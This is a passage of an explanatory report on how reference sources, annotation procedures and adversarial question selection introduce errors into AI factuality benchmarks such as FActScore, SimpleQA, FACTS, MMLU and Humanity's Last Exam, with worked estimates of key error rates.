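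Three out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, because the sample is small. If a tenth of ChatGPT's unsupported facts were true, its score would rise from 58.3% to about 61.5%, and the order of the three systems would stay the same. The choice of people also favours Wikipedia, because Min and colleagues selected only people who have a page. An evaluator who asked for biographies of local councillors or junior researchers would find many true facts that Wikipedia lacks.

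A source's failure to mention something is stronger evidence against some claims than others. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, they classed seven as errors because the relevant pages left out something they would have expected to find there if it were true. These included claims that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions, and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities over the years. Film pages usually list their casts, so the missing name is fair evidence against the claim about Faye. Biographies often leave out charitable donations, so their absence from Kang's page is little reason to doubt that he made any.

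### Searching the web instead

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of an encyclopedia. It rewrites each atomic fact to make sense on its own, drops facts irrelevant to the request, and sends Google a series of queries for each remaining fact, five by default. A language model then classifies each fact by whether the search results support it.

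To compare the two approaches, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three annotators check 786 atomic facts from biographies, using any source on the internet. They took the majority verdict as the truth and measured how often each method agreed with it. They also tested their own method, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only if the page doesn't support the fact.

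| Method | Where it looks | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Google, five queries per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google query if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's agreement was low even though the earlier finding was that Wikipedia lacked only three of 30 facts, probably mostly because FActScore looks at a single page. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. An encyclopedia can therefore cover facts well even when the method that searches it misses many of them, so evaluators should measure the coverage of each separately.

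SAFE made five times as many queries per fact as BAFE's fallback but agreed with the annotators less often. Zhao and colleagues explain that many of SAFE's results were duplicates, and that Google returns short extracts that often lack context, whereas a Wikipedia page gives a fuller account. However, the comparison favours methods that use the web, because the annotators used it too. If a false story has spread widely online, the annotators and the search-based methods may all accept it, and this would appear in the table as agreement.

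Searching more sources also makes it easier to find support for a false answer. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models to write biographies for names that several people share, using passages from Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the date of death to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes no real person.

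Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the page that best fits the group, and check the whole group against that page alone. This lowered the scores of two open models by 8% to 16%. They chose the names for their ambiguity, so the effect on ordinary biographies should be smaller. But their solution is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues. Restricting the check to one page catches the composite Dick Hanley, but it also rejects the true statement about Taylor Hackford. A good method would check facts about a person against that person's page, but allow facts about films, places and other people to be checked against their own pages.

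### Medical answers against four references

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, measured directly how much a score depends on the reference. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients. A language model rewrote the doctors' replies in a chatbot's style, with explanations and sympathetic remarks but without new diagnoses or treatments. Huang and colleagues split the rewritten answers into claims and checked the same claims in four ways:

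- Against the doctor's original reply, the answers scored 93.4% on average.
- Against a medical collection made up of PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls and textbooks, they scored 63.0%.
- Against the memory of GPT-4o, with no text to consult, they scored 70.5%.
- Against the memory of OpenBioLLM, a model specialized in medicine, they scored 95.1%.

The comparison between the doctor's reply and the medical collection best isolates the effect of the reference, because the same model, Mistral Small, judged the claims against both. Changing only the reference lowered the answers' scores by 30 points.

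Neither figure gives the share of true claims. The rewritten answers came from the doctors' replies, so a score of 93.4% mostly shows that the rewriting was faithful to them, which is grounding rather than factuality. The 63.0% doesn't mean that more than a third of the claims were false. Huang and colleagues found that claims were wrongly rejected mainly because there was no relevant passage to check them against, either because the search missed it or because the collection didn't contain one. Some claims, such as a remark that somebody had spoken to the patient's doctor, can't be checked in any textbook. OpenBioLLM's 95.1% is too high because the model tended to accept even badly formed claims that nobody could verify.

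Wikipedia's breadth helps with biographies, but it was a disadvantage in the medical collection. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from that collection because searches for medical claims sometimes returned the plots of television programmes and films. A model that checks a claim about a disease against a hospital drama could accept or reject the claim for the wrong reason, even though the article on the drama is accurate.

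The software that splits answers into statements and checks them against a source also affects the score. With FActScore's splitting method, the same medical answers scored only 45.3% against the medical collection, because the method produced many fragments that made no sense alone. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) kept Wikipedia as the source but replaced the models that split and checked the biographies with open ones. GPT-4's score was 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under two automatic versions from the original work. Across ten models, the new scores still correlated with both older sets at above 0.99. FActScore is therefore much more reliable for comparing two models' accuracy than for estimating the percentage of a model's statements that are true. A score means little unless the evaluator also reports the source, its date and the checking models.

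### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

Evaluators usually stop looking up a claim once they find a passage that supports it. This is safe only if no other passage in the corpus contradicts that one. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Wikipedia meets this condition.

CLAIRE is a system that takes an atomic fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against it. It searches in several rounds, using what it has found to choose the next query, and looks for details that distinguish people or places with the same name. Its developers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as potentially contradicted, and people who reviewed the evidence confirmed 23 of them.

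This gives a rate of 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions, and nobody searched by hand for those it missed. The sample is small, so a cautious estimate is that at least 1.6% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else in Wikipedia. Across the whole encyclopedia, the interval corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million conflicting facts.

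Wikipedia's true error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3%. When two statements conflict, both count as contradicted even though one may be right, so the figure overstates the errors among the facts it counts. It also leaves out errors that no other page contradicts, including those repeated on several pages.

Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, including 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, and conclude that reliability varies between fields. These figures are hard to use because all those quoted are above the overall rate of 3.3%, and in the appendix they are described as a distribution of *potentially* inconsistent claims, without the number of facts sampled in each subject. If 17.7% is history's share of the flagged claims, it may only reflect the large amount of history on Wikipedia.

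Wikipedia's contradictions carry over into datasets built from it. FEVEROUS contains claims that annotators labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% (±0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported. In AmbigQA, a set of questions written so that each should have only one answer in Wikipedia, the figure was 4.0% (±1.1 points). A model can lose credit on such an item for an answer that Wikipedia also contains.

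One FEVEROUS claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table of the dukes dates the creation of the title 23 years earlier. An annotator who followed the instructions correctly would label the claim as supported if they found the article first, but as refuted if they found the table first.

The conflict alone isn't enough to tell which date is wrong, and both could be. Choosing between them takes further evidence, such as the royal act that created the title. The table's date is also the year François was born, so somebody may have entered his birth year in the wrong place. Semnani and colleagues conclude that the table is wrong.

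Counting the pages that agree on a claim is a poor way to judge whether it is true. If four pages give one date and a fifth gives another, the four may have copied one another, and the fifth may be the only one an editor has checked.

Some conflicts don't come from a simple mistake. Semnani and colleagues sorted 331 contradictions from a separate, larger collection and found that 54.7% concerned numbers, including 23.0% where the figures differed by a single unit. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of a term. One Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, a list dates it to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th, and a third page gives "28th or 27th century". The third page may be the most accurate, because the historical evidence does not fix the century. An answer key based on either of the other pages would present an uncertain date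 as settled.

Evaluators can limit the damage from errors in a reference corpus by searching for evidence against a claim even after finding support, and by setting the claim aside if they find both. BAFE doesn't search Google for a fact that passes its Wikipedia check. This saves searches and is usually right, but if the Wikipedia page is wrong, BAFE accepts the error. Searching for contradictions, however, can flag sound facts. Reviewers rejected 21 of the 44 contradictions CLAIRE flagged, so an evaluator who trusted the system without human review would discard about as many sound facts as contradicted ones.

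### Two websites, one source

The usual way to guard against a mistake in one source is to check another, so each SimpleQA question needed pages from at least two websites. A second website helps only if it got its information independently of the first.

Suppose two sources are each wrong about 5% of facts. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same fact only 0.25% of the time, and they will give the same wrong answer even less often. If the second source copies everything from the first, they will always agree and will be wrong together 5% of the time, so consulting the second adds nothing. If it copies half of its facts and researches the rest, they will be wrong together about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times as often as independent sources. An annotator who sees only that the two sources agree can't tell which of these cases applies.

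Copying is hard to spot when information flows from Wikipedia to a newspaper and back. In 2011 an anonymous prankster wrote on Wikipedia that a Scottish scientist called Alan MacMasters had invented the electric toaster. According to the online magazine Inverse, MacMasters was really a university friend of the prankster, and the article's portrait was a hastily edited photo. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* reports that the story fooled newspapers, teachers and officials for more than a decade, until a 15-year-old pupil in Kent raised doubts.

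Inverse presents the hoax as an example of circular editing, also known as *citogenesis*. Somebody adds a false statement to Wikipedia without a source, a journalist repeats it in an article, and a later editor cites that article as the source. The statement would then appear to satisfy Wikipedia's verifiability policy, because it has a citation to a real publication and editors usually can't tell where a journalist got a fact. An annotator who looked up the inventor of the toaster in those years could have found an encyclopedia and a newspaper in agreement and recorded MacMasters as the reference answer.

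One way to detect such a loop is to check when the claim first appeared. If a claim about the 1890s can't be found before a Wikipedia edit in 2011, later articles that repeat it shouldn't count as further evidence. A better test is to ask where each source could have got its information. A patent from the period would be independent evidence about the toaster, since nobody could have copied it from Wikipedia. Two newspapers that rely on the same news agency count as one source.

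Language models make copying easier, as Grokipedia's copied articles show, and AI-written text can also enter Wikipedia. Some of the eight experienced editors who tried CLAIRE valued it for checking AI-generated content, which suggests that they expect to deal with such text but doesn't show how much of it Wikipedia contains. If a claim that a model invented stays in an article, an evaluator may later use that article to check a related model, and the two will agree because the claim came from a model.

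The benchmarks SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and LongWiki all rely heavily on Wikipedia, so a mistake there can lead all three to mark the same false answer as correct. They come from different teams and use different questions and methods, so good results on all three are some evidence that a model's success doesn't depend on one team's wording or grading. But a test built on court records, company filings or medical reference works would add more independent evidence than a fourth test based on Wikipedia.

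## Writing and checking the reference answers

Even a reliable source can lead to a bad reference answer, because an annotator may misread it or write a question that it doesn't settle. Benchmark builders therefore have other people check each item. How well this works depends on what the checkers see before they decide, which sources they consult, and whether they check the items before or after the builders select hard questions.

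### How OpenAI made SimpleQA

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write the questions and answers. Wei and colleagues list the rules for a question:

- It must have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin are both correct, so the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company".
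- The answer must not change. A question about Meredith's partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy* has to name a season.
- A web page must support the answer, and the writer has to supply the link.
- At least one of four OpenAI models must get it wrong. The writers graded the four replies themselves. For most of the project all four came from versions of GPT-4, but towards the end OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.
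- It must be answerable as of December 31, 2023, so that the test is fair to any model whose training data runs at least to that date.

ChatGPT screened the questions for faults such as missing units, and the writers revised the ones it flagged.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer and supplied up to three links. This annotator also said whether the question had one indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. OpenAI dropped the question if the annotator said no to either, or if ChatGPT classified the two answers as not matching. OpenAI also required the two annotators' links to include at least two different websites.

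Having two annotators answer blind helps expose misreadings, since two people seldom misread a page in the same way. The rule about websites is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the combined list of links. Both annotators could take the answer from Wikipedia as long as one of them also listed another site. This was probably common, because Wikipedia is a listed source for many of the questions.

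### The 3% estimate

OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 questions drawn at random from the finished set. ChatGPT graded 94.4% of these answers as correct. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 and found four causes:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected an answer that was correct | 15 |
| The third annotator's answer was incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
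| The third annotator contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The 28 faulty items make up 2.8% of the sample, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of around 3%. Some were ambiguous, such as a question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, sources disagreed about the answer, such as the date of Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A third group had more than one correct answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a model can name a correct year and still be marked wrong.

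Sampling error alone gives the true rate a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 4.0%. The estimate is also probably too low, because Wei and colleagues didn't review the 944 matches and so could find a fault only when the third annotator gave a different answer. On the Lennon question, a third annotator might pick the recorded year half the time. If every fault were like this, the 28 they found would imply another 28 they missed, and the true rate would be 5.6%. They also couldn't have found a wrong date that all three annotators copied from the same page.

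### Checking a model's draft

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues told the annotators who checked Gemini's drafts to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no source supporting it, or if sources disagreed. The last rule is stricter than SimpleQA's procedure, in which a disputed fact could survive if both annotators happened to find sources on the same side. When an annotator corrected an item, a new annotator either finalized it or threw it out.

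Many questions in FACTS Search combine several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the 1960 Olympics, and the reference answer is 5821. Three raters checked each question and answer on three points:

- *Correctness*: a Google search confirms the answer.
- *Uniqueness*: no different answer would also be correct.
- *Immutability*: the answer is unlikely to change in the next five years.

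Google kept a question only if all three raters approved it on every point. If each rater independently overlooks 20% of wrong answers, only 0.8% of wrong answers will get past all three. The rule also discards good questions. If each rater independently rejects 10% of them by mistake, 27% will be lost. Google could accept that loss because software had generated most of the questions. But the raters saw the answer before they judged it, so a rater in a hurry might accept 5821 because it looks about right for three birth years, and the other two might do the same.

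### Whether a draft sways the checker

In medicine, reviewers face a similar choice when they copy figures from published trials into tables. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues using data from 30 randomized trials. Two reviewers who extracted the data independently made fewer errors than one reviewer whose work a second person verified, but they took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled results of the trials differed only slightly between the two methods.

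Drafts from a language model can pull people strongly towards the model's opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, groups of five labelled the themes in excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19. All five chose 8% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they worked unaided, and 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggestions.

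Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. An evaluator who used the second set would greatly overestimate how well the model matches independent human judgment. The effect should be smaller for facts, because annotators are easier to sway on whether a remark expresses "vaccine hesitancy" than on an album's release date.

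In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check a model's factual answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, after replacing about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and another had a language model's explanation of the answer. People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs.

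The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they caught very different shares of the wrong answers. The published averages imply that people with the explanation caught roughly 40%, those with the article 74%, and those with the paragraphs 81%. The explanation group's overall accuracy was similar because it rejected very few correct answers. Someone who checks an answer key should worry more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting correct ones, because the builder can replace a good question that was rejected.

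Everyone in that study saw the draft, so it measures the effect of adding an explanation, not the effect of the draft. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. People judged sentences written by Gemini and received different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The paper looks closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. The verdict alone did no statistically significant harm. Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

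Some evidence also supports using drafts. In a pilot study reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials with an accuracy of 0.85 with a model's draft and 0.80 without one. They took 83 seconds per task with the draft and 114 without it. But two people are a very small sample, and the averages don't show how often the researchers accepted the model's mistakes.

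Annotators for FACTS Parametric received a short answer and a link, without an argument for the answer. Irons and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between their groups on short, simple answers, so the bias in Parametric is probably modest. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Builders could likewise reveal the draft only after the annotator has recorded an answer.

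### ListQA and its measured error rate

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes a more recent procedure, used at Amazon for 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. One question is which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for an MTV choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The reference answer has three songs.

Forty-four annotators wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia tables, and someone else checked each item. The checkers approved 39% as they stood, sent 51% for correction and discarded 10%, so a single annotator's first attempt is evidently not good enough to serve as a reference. At least one further reviewer verified each correction. Most flags were for typing errors or vague wording, but the checkers also flagged inaccurate data 768 times and missing list items 532 times.

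Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then audited 481 finished questions and found errors in eight (1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 3.2%). This is a good result for lists, because each additional item is another chance for error. If each item had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of five-item lists would contain an error.

But the figure doesn't show that ListQA is more accurate than SimpleQA, because the two teams measured different things. SimpleQA's third annotator had to find the answer independently on the web. ListQA's audit compared each answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so it could detect a copying mistake but not a mistake in the table. If the table omits a nominated song, the list still passes the audit, and a model that names the song loses credit. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that they didn't check completeness against other sources.

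### What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers often report agreement as a sign of quality, but what a given percentage shows depends on how likely people are to agree by chance. Two people who independently write "October 23, 2018" are very unlikely to have matched by chance, but chance agreement is much more likely when they only choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate". Two raters who each click "accurate" 95% of the time without reading anything will agree on 90.5% of items.

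Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If the two raters agreed on 91% of items, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that kappa doesn't apply to ListQA because each annotator wrote different questions. That is true of writing the questions, but they could have measured agreement on the answers by having the checkers answer the questions before seeing the reference.

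Even agreement well above chance shows only that the annotators reached the same answer. How strongly it is evidence that the answer is true depends on which sources they used. Suppose web pages give the wrong answer to 2% of questions, and each annotator misreads a page 4% of the time. If two annotators use pages with independent information, each will be wrong on about 6% of questions, and both will be wrong on about 0.35%. Even if they always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, fewer than 0.4% of their matching answers would be wrong.

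If both annotators read the same page, comparing their answers still removes nearly all the misreadings, but it can't remove the page's errors. About 2% of their matching answers will therefore be wrong, and adding more annotators who read the same page won't lower that figure.

Philosophers have noticed the same problem with juries. Condorcet's classical jury model implies that a large enough majority of competent, independent jurors is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors' votes usually depend on shared evidence rather than directly on what happened. When that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help.

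In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, single unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five raters with independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently tended to go wrong on the same sentences, perhaps because those were harder or because the same misleading pages came up in their searches.

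### How selecting hard questions collects mistakes

SimpleQA, FACTS and Humanity's Last Exam all use adversarial selection, keeping questions that models fail. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it.

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 questions in a pool (3%) have wrong reference answers, and a benchmark keeps only the questions that a model fails. If the model fails 95% of the wrongly keyed questions and passes the rest by giving the same wrong answer as the key, the benchmark keeps 285 of them. If the model also fails 20% of the 9,700 sound questions, the benchmark keeps 1,940 of those, and about 13% of its questions (285 of 2,225) are wrongly keyed. If a better model fails just as many wrongly keyed questions but only 5% of the sound ones, the benchmark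 keeps 485 sound questions, and the wrongly keyed share rises to 37% (285 of 770).

In general, if π is the key error rate of the pool, *c* the share of wrongly keyed questions that the model fails, and *s* the share of sound questions that it fails, the key error rate after selection is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)s).

As models improve, *s* falls while *c* stays high, so a selection that was fairly harmless for a weak model can ruin a benchmark for a strong one.

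The calculation assumes that the builders grade the model against the unchecked key and keep every question it fails. The 95% value for *c* is also a guess. If the model learned the same error from Wikipedia that the annotator copied, its answer will match the key and the builders will drop the question. If *c* were 60%, 27% of the questions selected with the better model would have wrong answers in the key, instead of 37%.

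*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that computer vision models fail. By one relabelling, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong. 28% of the images that a single older model failed had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in one group failed, 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels.

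These figures imply that the single model failed only about 63% of the mislabelled images, and that only about 21% of them were failed by all 66 models. Both rates are far below 95%, presumably because the models had trained on labels with similar faults and sometimes reproduced them. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images were failed by all 66 models, so wrong labels were still overrepresented among the images that all 66 failed.

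The remedy is to recheck the questions after the selection. SimpleQA collected its blind second answers after the writers had tested their questions on models, and Google's annotators checked Parametric after the five open-weight models had failed the questions. That order is right, but it leaves the checkers with more errors to catch. If 13% of the selected questions have wrong reference answers and the checkers catch four out of five, about 3% of the reference answers in the final benchmark will be wrong. If 37% have wrong reference answers, the same checkers will leave more than 10%.

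After the three raters had finished checking FACTS Search, Google removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Filtering after the check can raise the share of wrong reference answers, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer and so those questions tend to stay in. The effect here was probably small. Earlier Gemini models without search had answered only 30% of the questions in the largest subset, and if Flash failed 70% of the questions with correct reference answers, an error rate of 1% would rise to about 1.4%. The rate could rise much more if the model used for filtering knew most of the answers.

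A benchmark can stay hard after its answers are rechecked. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 models had got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Other models' accuracy rose from 22% to only 44%. AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers (10.5%) than the ordinary benchmark Guo compared it with (19.2%), possibly because its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

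The check that takes the least work for an existing benchmark is to review only the questions that models fail. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one of several models got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' failures. As Vendrow and colleagues point out, this method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. To find those, reviewers need to check a random sample of the questions that every model passes.

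## Auditing a finished answer key for errors

Auditors of a finished answer key may want to estimate how many reference answers are wrong, or to find and fix the wrong ones. An estimate requires a random sample, but auditors find errors faster if they start with the questions most likely to have them. Auditors also define errors differently, so two error rates for the same benchmark can differ widely and both be correct.

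### Having experts redo the questions

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students helped collect from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 100 random questions from each subject that 14 experts reviewed.

The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the key had recorded that option. Where they could find the original source, they checked it. This procedure separates unclear questions from wrong answers. An econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" is useless without the equation, but nobody can say that its reference answer is wrong. By contrast, a virology question had a wrong reference answer, which was to send the American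 army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

Experts reviewed the same number of MMLU questions in every subject and found a fault of some kind in more than 9% of them. Some subjects are much larger than others, and after adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions. The reference answer was wrong for about a third of the 100, another 14 or 15 questions were unclear, and a few had more than one correct option. The key error rate in virology is therefore about a third rather than 57%, and the rate for MMLU as a whole must also be below 6.49%. Many of the virology questions with wrong answers were easy, such as which description fits a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect an error in copying the questions from a textbook.

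Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. Gema and colleagues measured agreement in five subjects with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. On whether a question had any error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Tracing a question to its source reveals copying mistakes better than mistakes in the source itself, and sometimes sources conflict. For one question, about how corrupt people in Ethiopia thought their political parties were in 2013, Our World in Data supports the reference answer but Transparency International's survey contradicts it.

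The other drawback is cost. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) calls a manual review of every question in a modern benchmark "prohibitively expensive", because there are thousands of questions and many need a specialist to check them. Even with 14 experts, MMLU-Redux examined less than half of MMLU.

### Searching the literature for contrary evidence

Humanity's Last Exam was a natural target for an audit because its makers selected questions that leading models failed, which concentrates wrong reference answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they offered $500,000 in prizes and logged more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 ended up in the public set. The reviewers had limited means of removing wrong answers, since they didn't have to verify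 a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Working with one of its agents and outside experts, it found that published research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers (plus or minus 3.7 points). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions, that the literature supported around half of the answers, and that the verdict on around 20% depended on interpretation.

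One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

A literature search can confirm a wrong answer if it turns up the same faulty source that the question's author used. Another question was how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after opening in a sterile environment, and the reference answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampoules, which should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also noticed that AI research tools often answer "one hour" because of a misleading slide in a presentation on the web. The question's author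 may have relied on the same slide.

Searches can also miss existing evidence. FutureHouse rejected the claim that adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar after finding no good source for it. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a single observation in an old entomology journal would make the reference answer correct. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* describes the 29% as incorrect or misleading based on published literature, but FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published evidence, some of which may be wrong.

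The benchmark's makers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Most of the difference from FutureHouse's 29% seems to come from the rule for flagging a question. The makers calculated that their figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The remaining four points are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, and may also reflect the makers' inclusion of health questions and their use of experts' judgments rather than published evidence. Both organisations had an interest in the result, since the makers would prefer a low figure and FutureHouse had noticed the errors while testing its own agent on these questions. The makers' 18% is about six times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA.

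### What HLE-Verified repaired

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, and some members belong to the group that develops the Qwen language models. Outside experts separately judged each question, its reference answer and its written solution. Several models then each attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

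Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, preserving what each question was meant to test. The team's own experts then chose one version or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 are in a separate set marked uncertain, each with a note on what kind of specialist could settle it.

When Zhai and colleagues checked Humanity's Last Exam, 668 questions passed at first and 1,832 (73%) didn't. Many of the questions that were repaired had a fault only in the written solution, which graders don't use. The team found that about half of the 1,832 had valid reference answers, so roughly 900 answers, or 37% of the benchmark, were either wrong or impossible for the team to verify.

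In biology and medicine, 38% of the answers to questions that failed the first stage were wrong. If questions in these subjects failed that stage as often as those in other subjects, 28% of all biology and medicine answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's figure. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the doubtful answers were uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues didn't attempt repairs in subjects where they thought experts couldn't reliably settle the answer.

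Some repairs depend on what the question's author meant. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the draft will be accepted if the same model plays both parts. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips may calculate slightly different numbers in the two roles. The repaired answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the formula for acceptance:

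r = min(1, P<sub>target</sub> / P<sub>draft</sub>) = 1,

where the two probabilities are those that each model gives to the same piece of text. The repair is right as theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the original. Adding "in theory" to the question would have settled the matter better than changing the answer alone.

Using models as evidence is a weakness of the method because, if they make the same mistake as the question's author, their answers will make a bad reference answer look correct. However, when Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on average, depending on the model. Unusually low confidence may therefore be a reason to reread a question, though not to change its answer.

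### Comparing the sources behind an answer

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions and the original SimpleQA had 4,326, which makes it look as if three-quarters of the originals were faulty. In fact, Haas and colleagues removed only a small share because of problems with the answers:

| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed | 145 |
| Publishers restrict how AI companies use the listed pages | 809 |
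| Duplicates, imbalance between topics or answer types, or too easy for current models | 2,372 |

The 145 questions with conflicting sources or ambiguous wording are 4% of those removed. To measure how common these problems were, we need the 145 as a share of all the questions whose sources Haas and colleagues examined. They examined sources for at least 1,145 questions, these 145 and the 1,000 they kept, so at most 13% had either problem.

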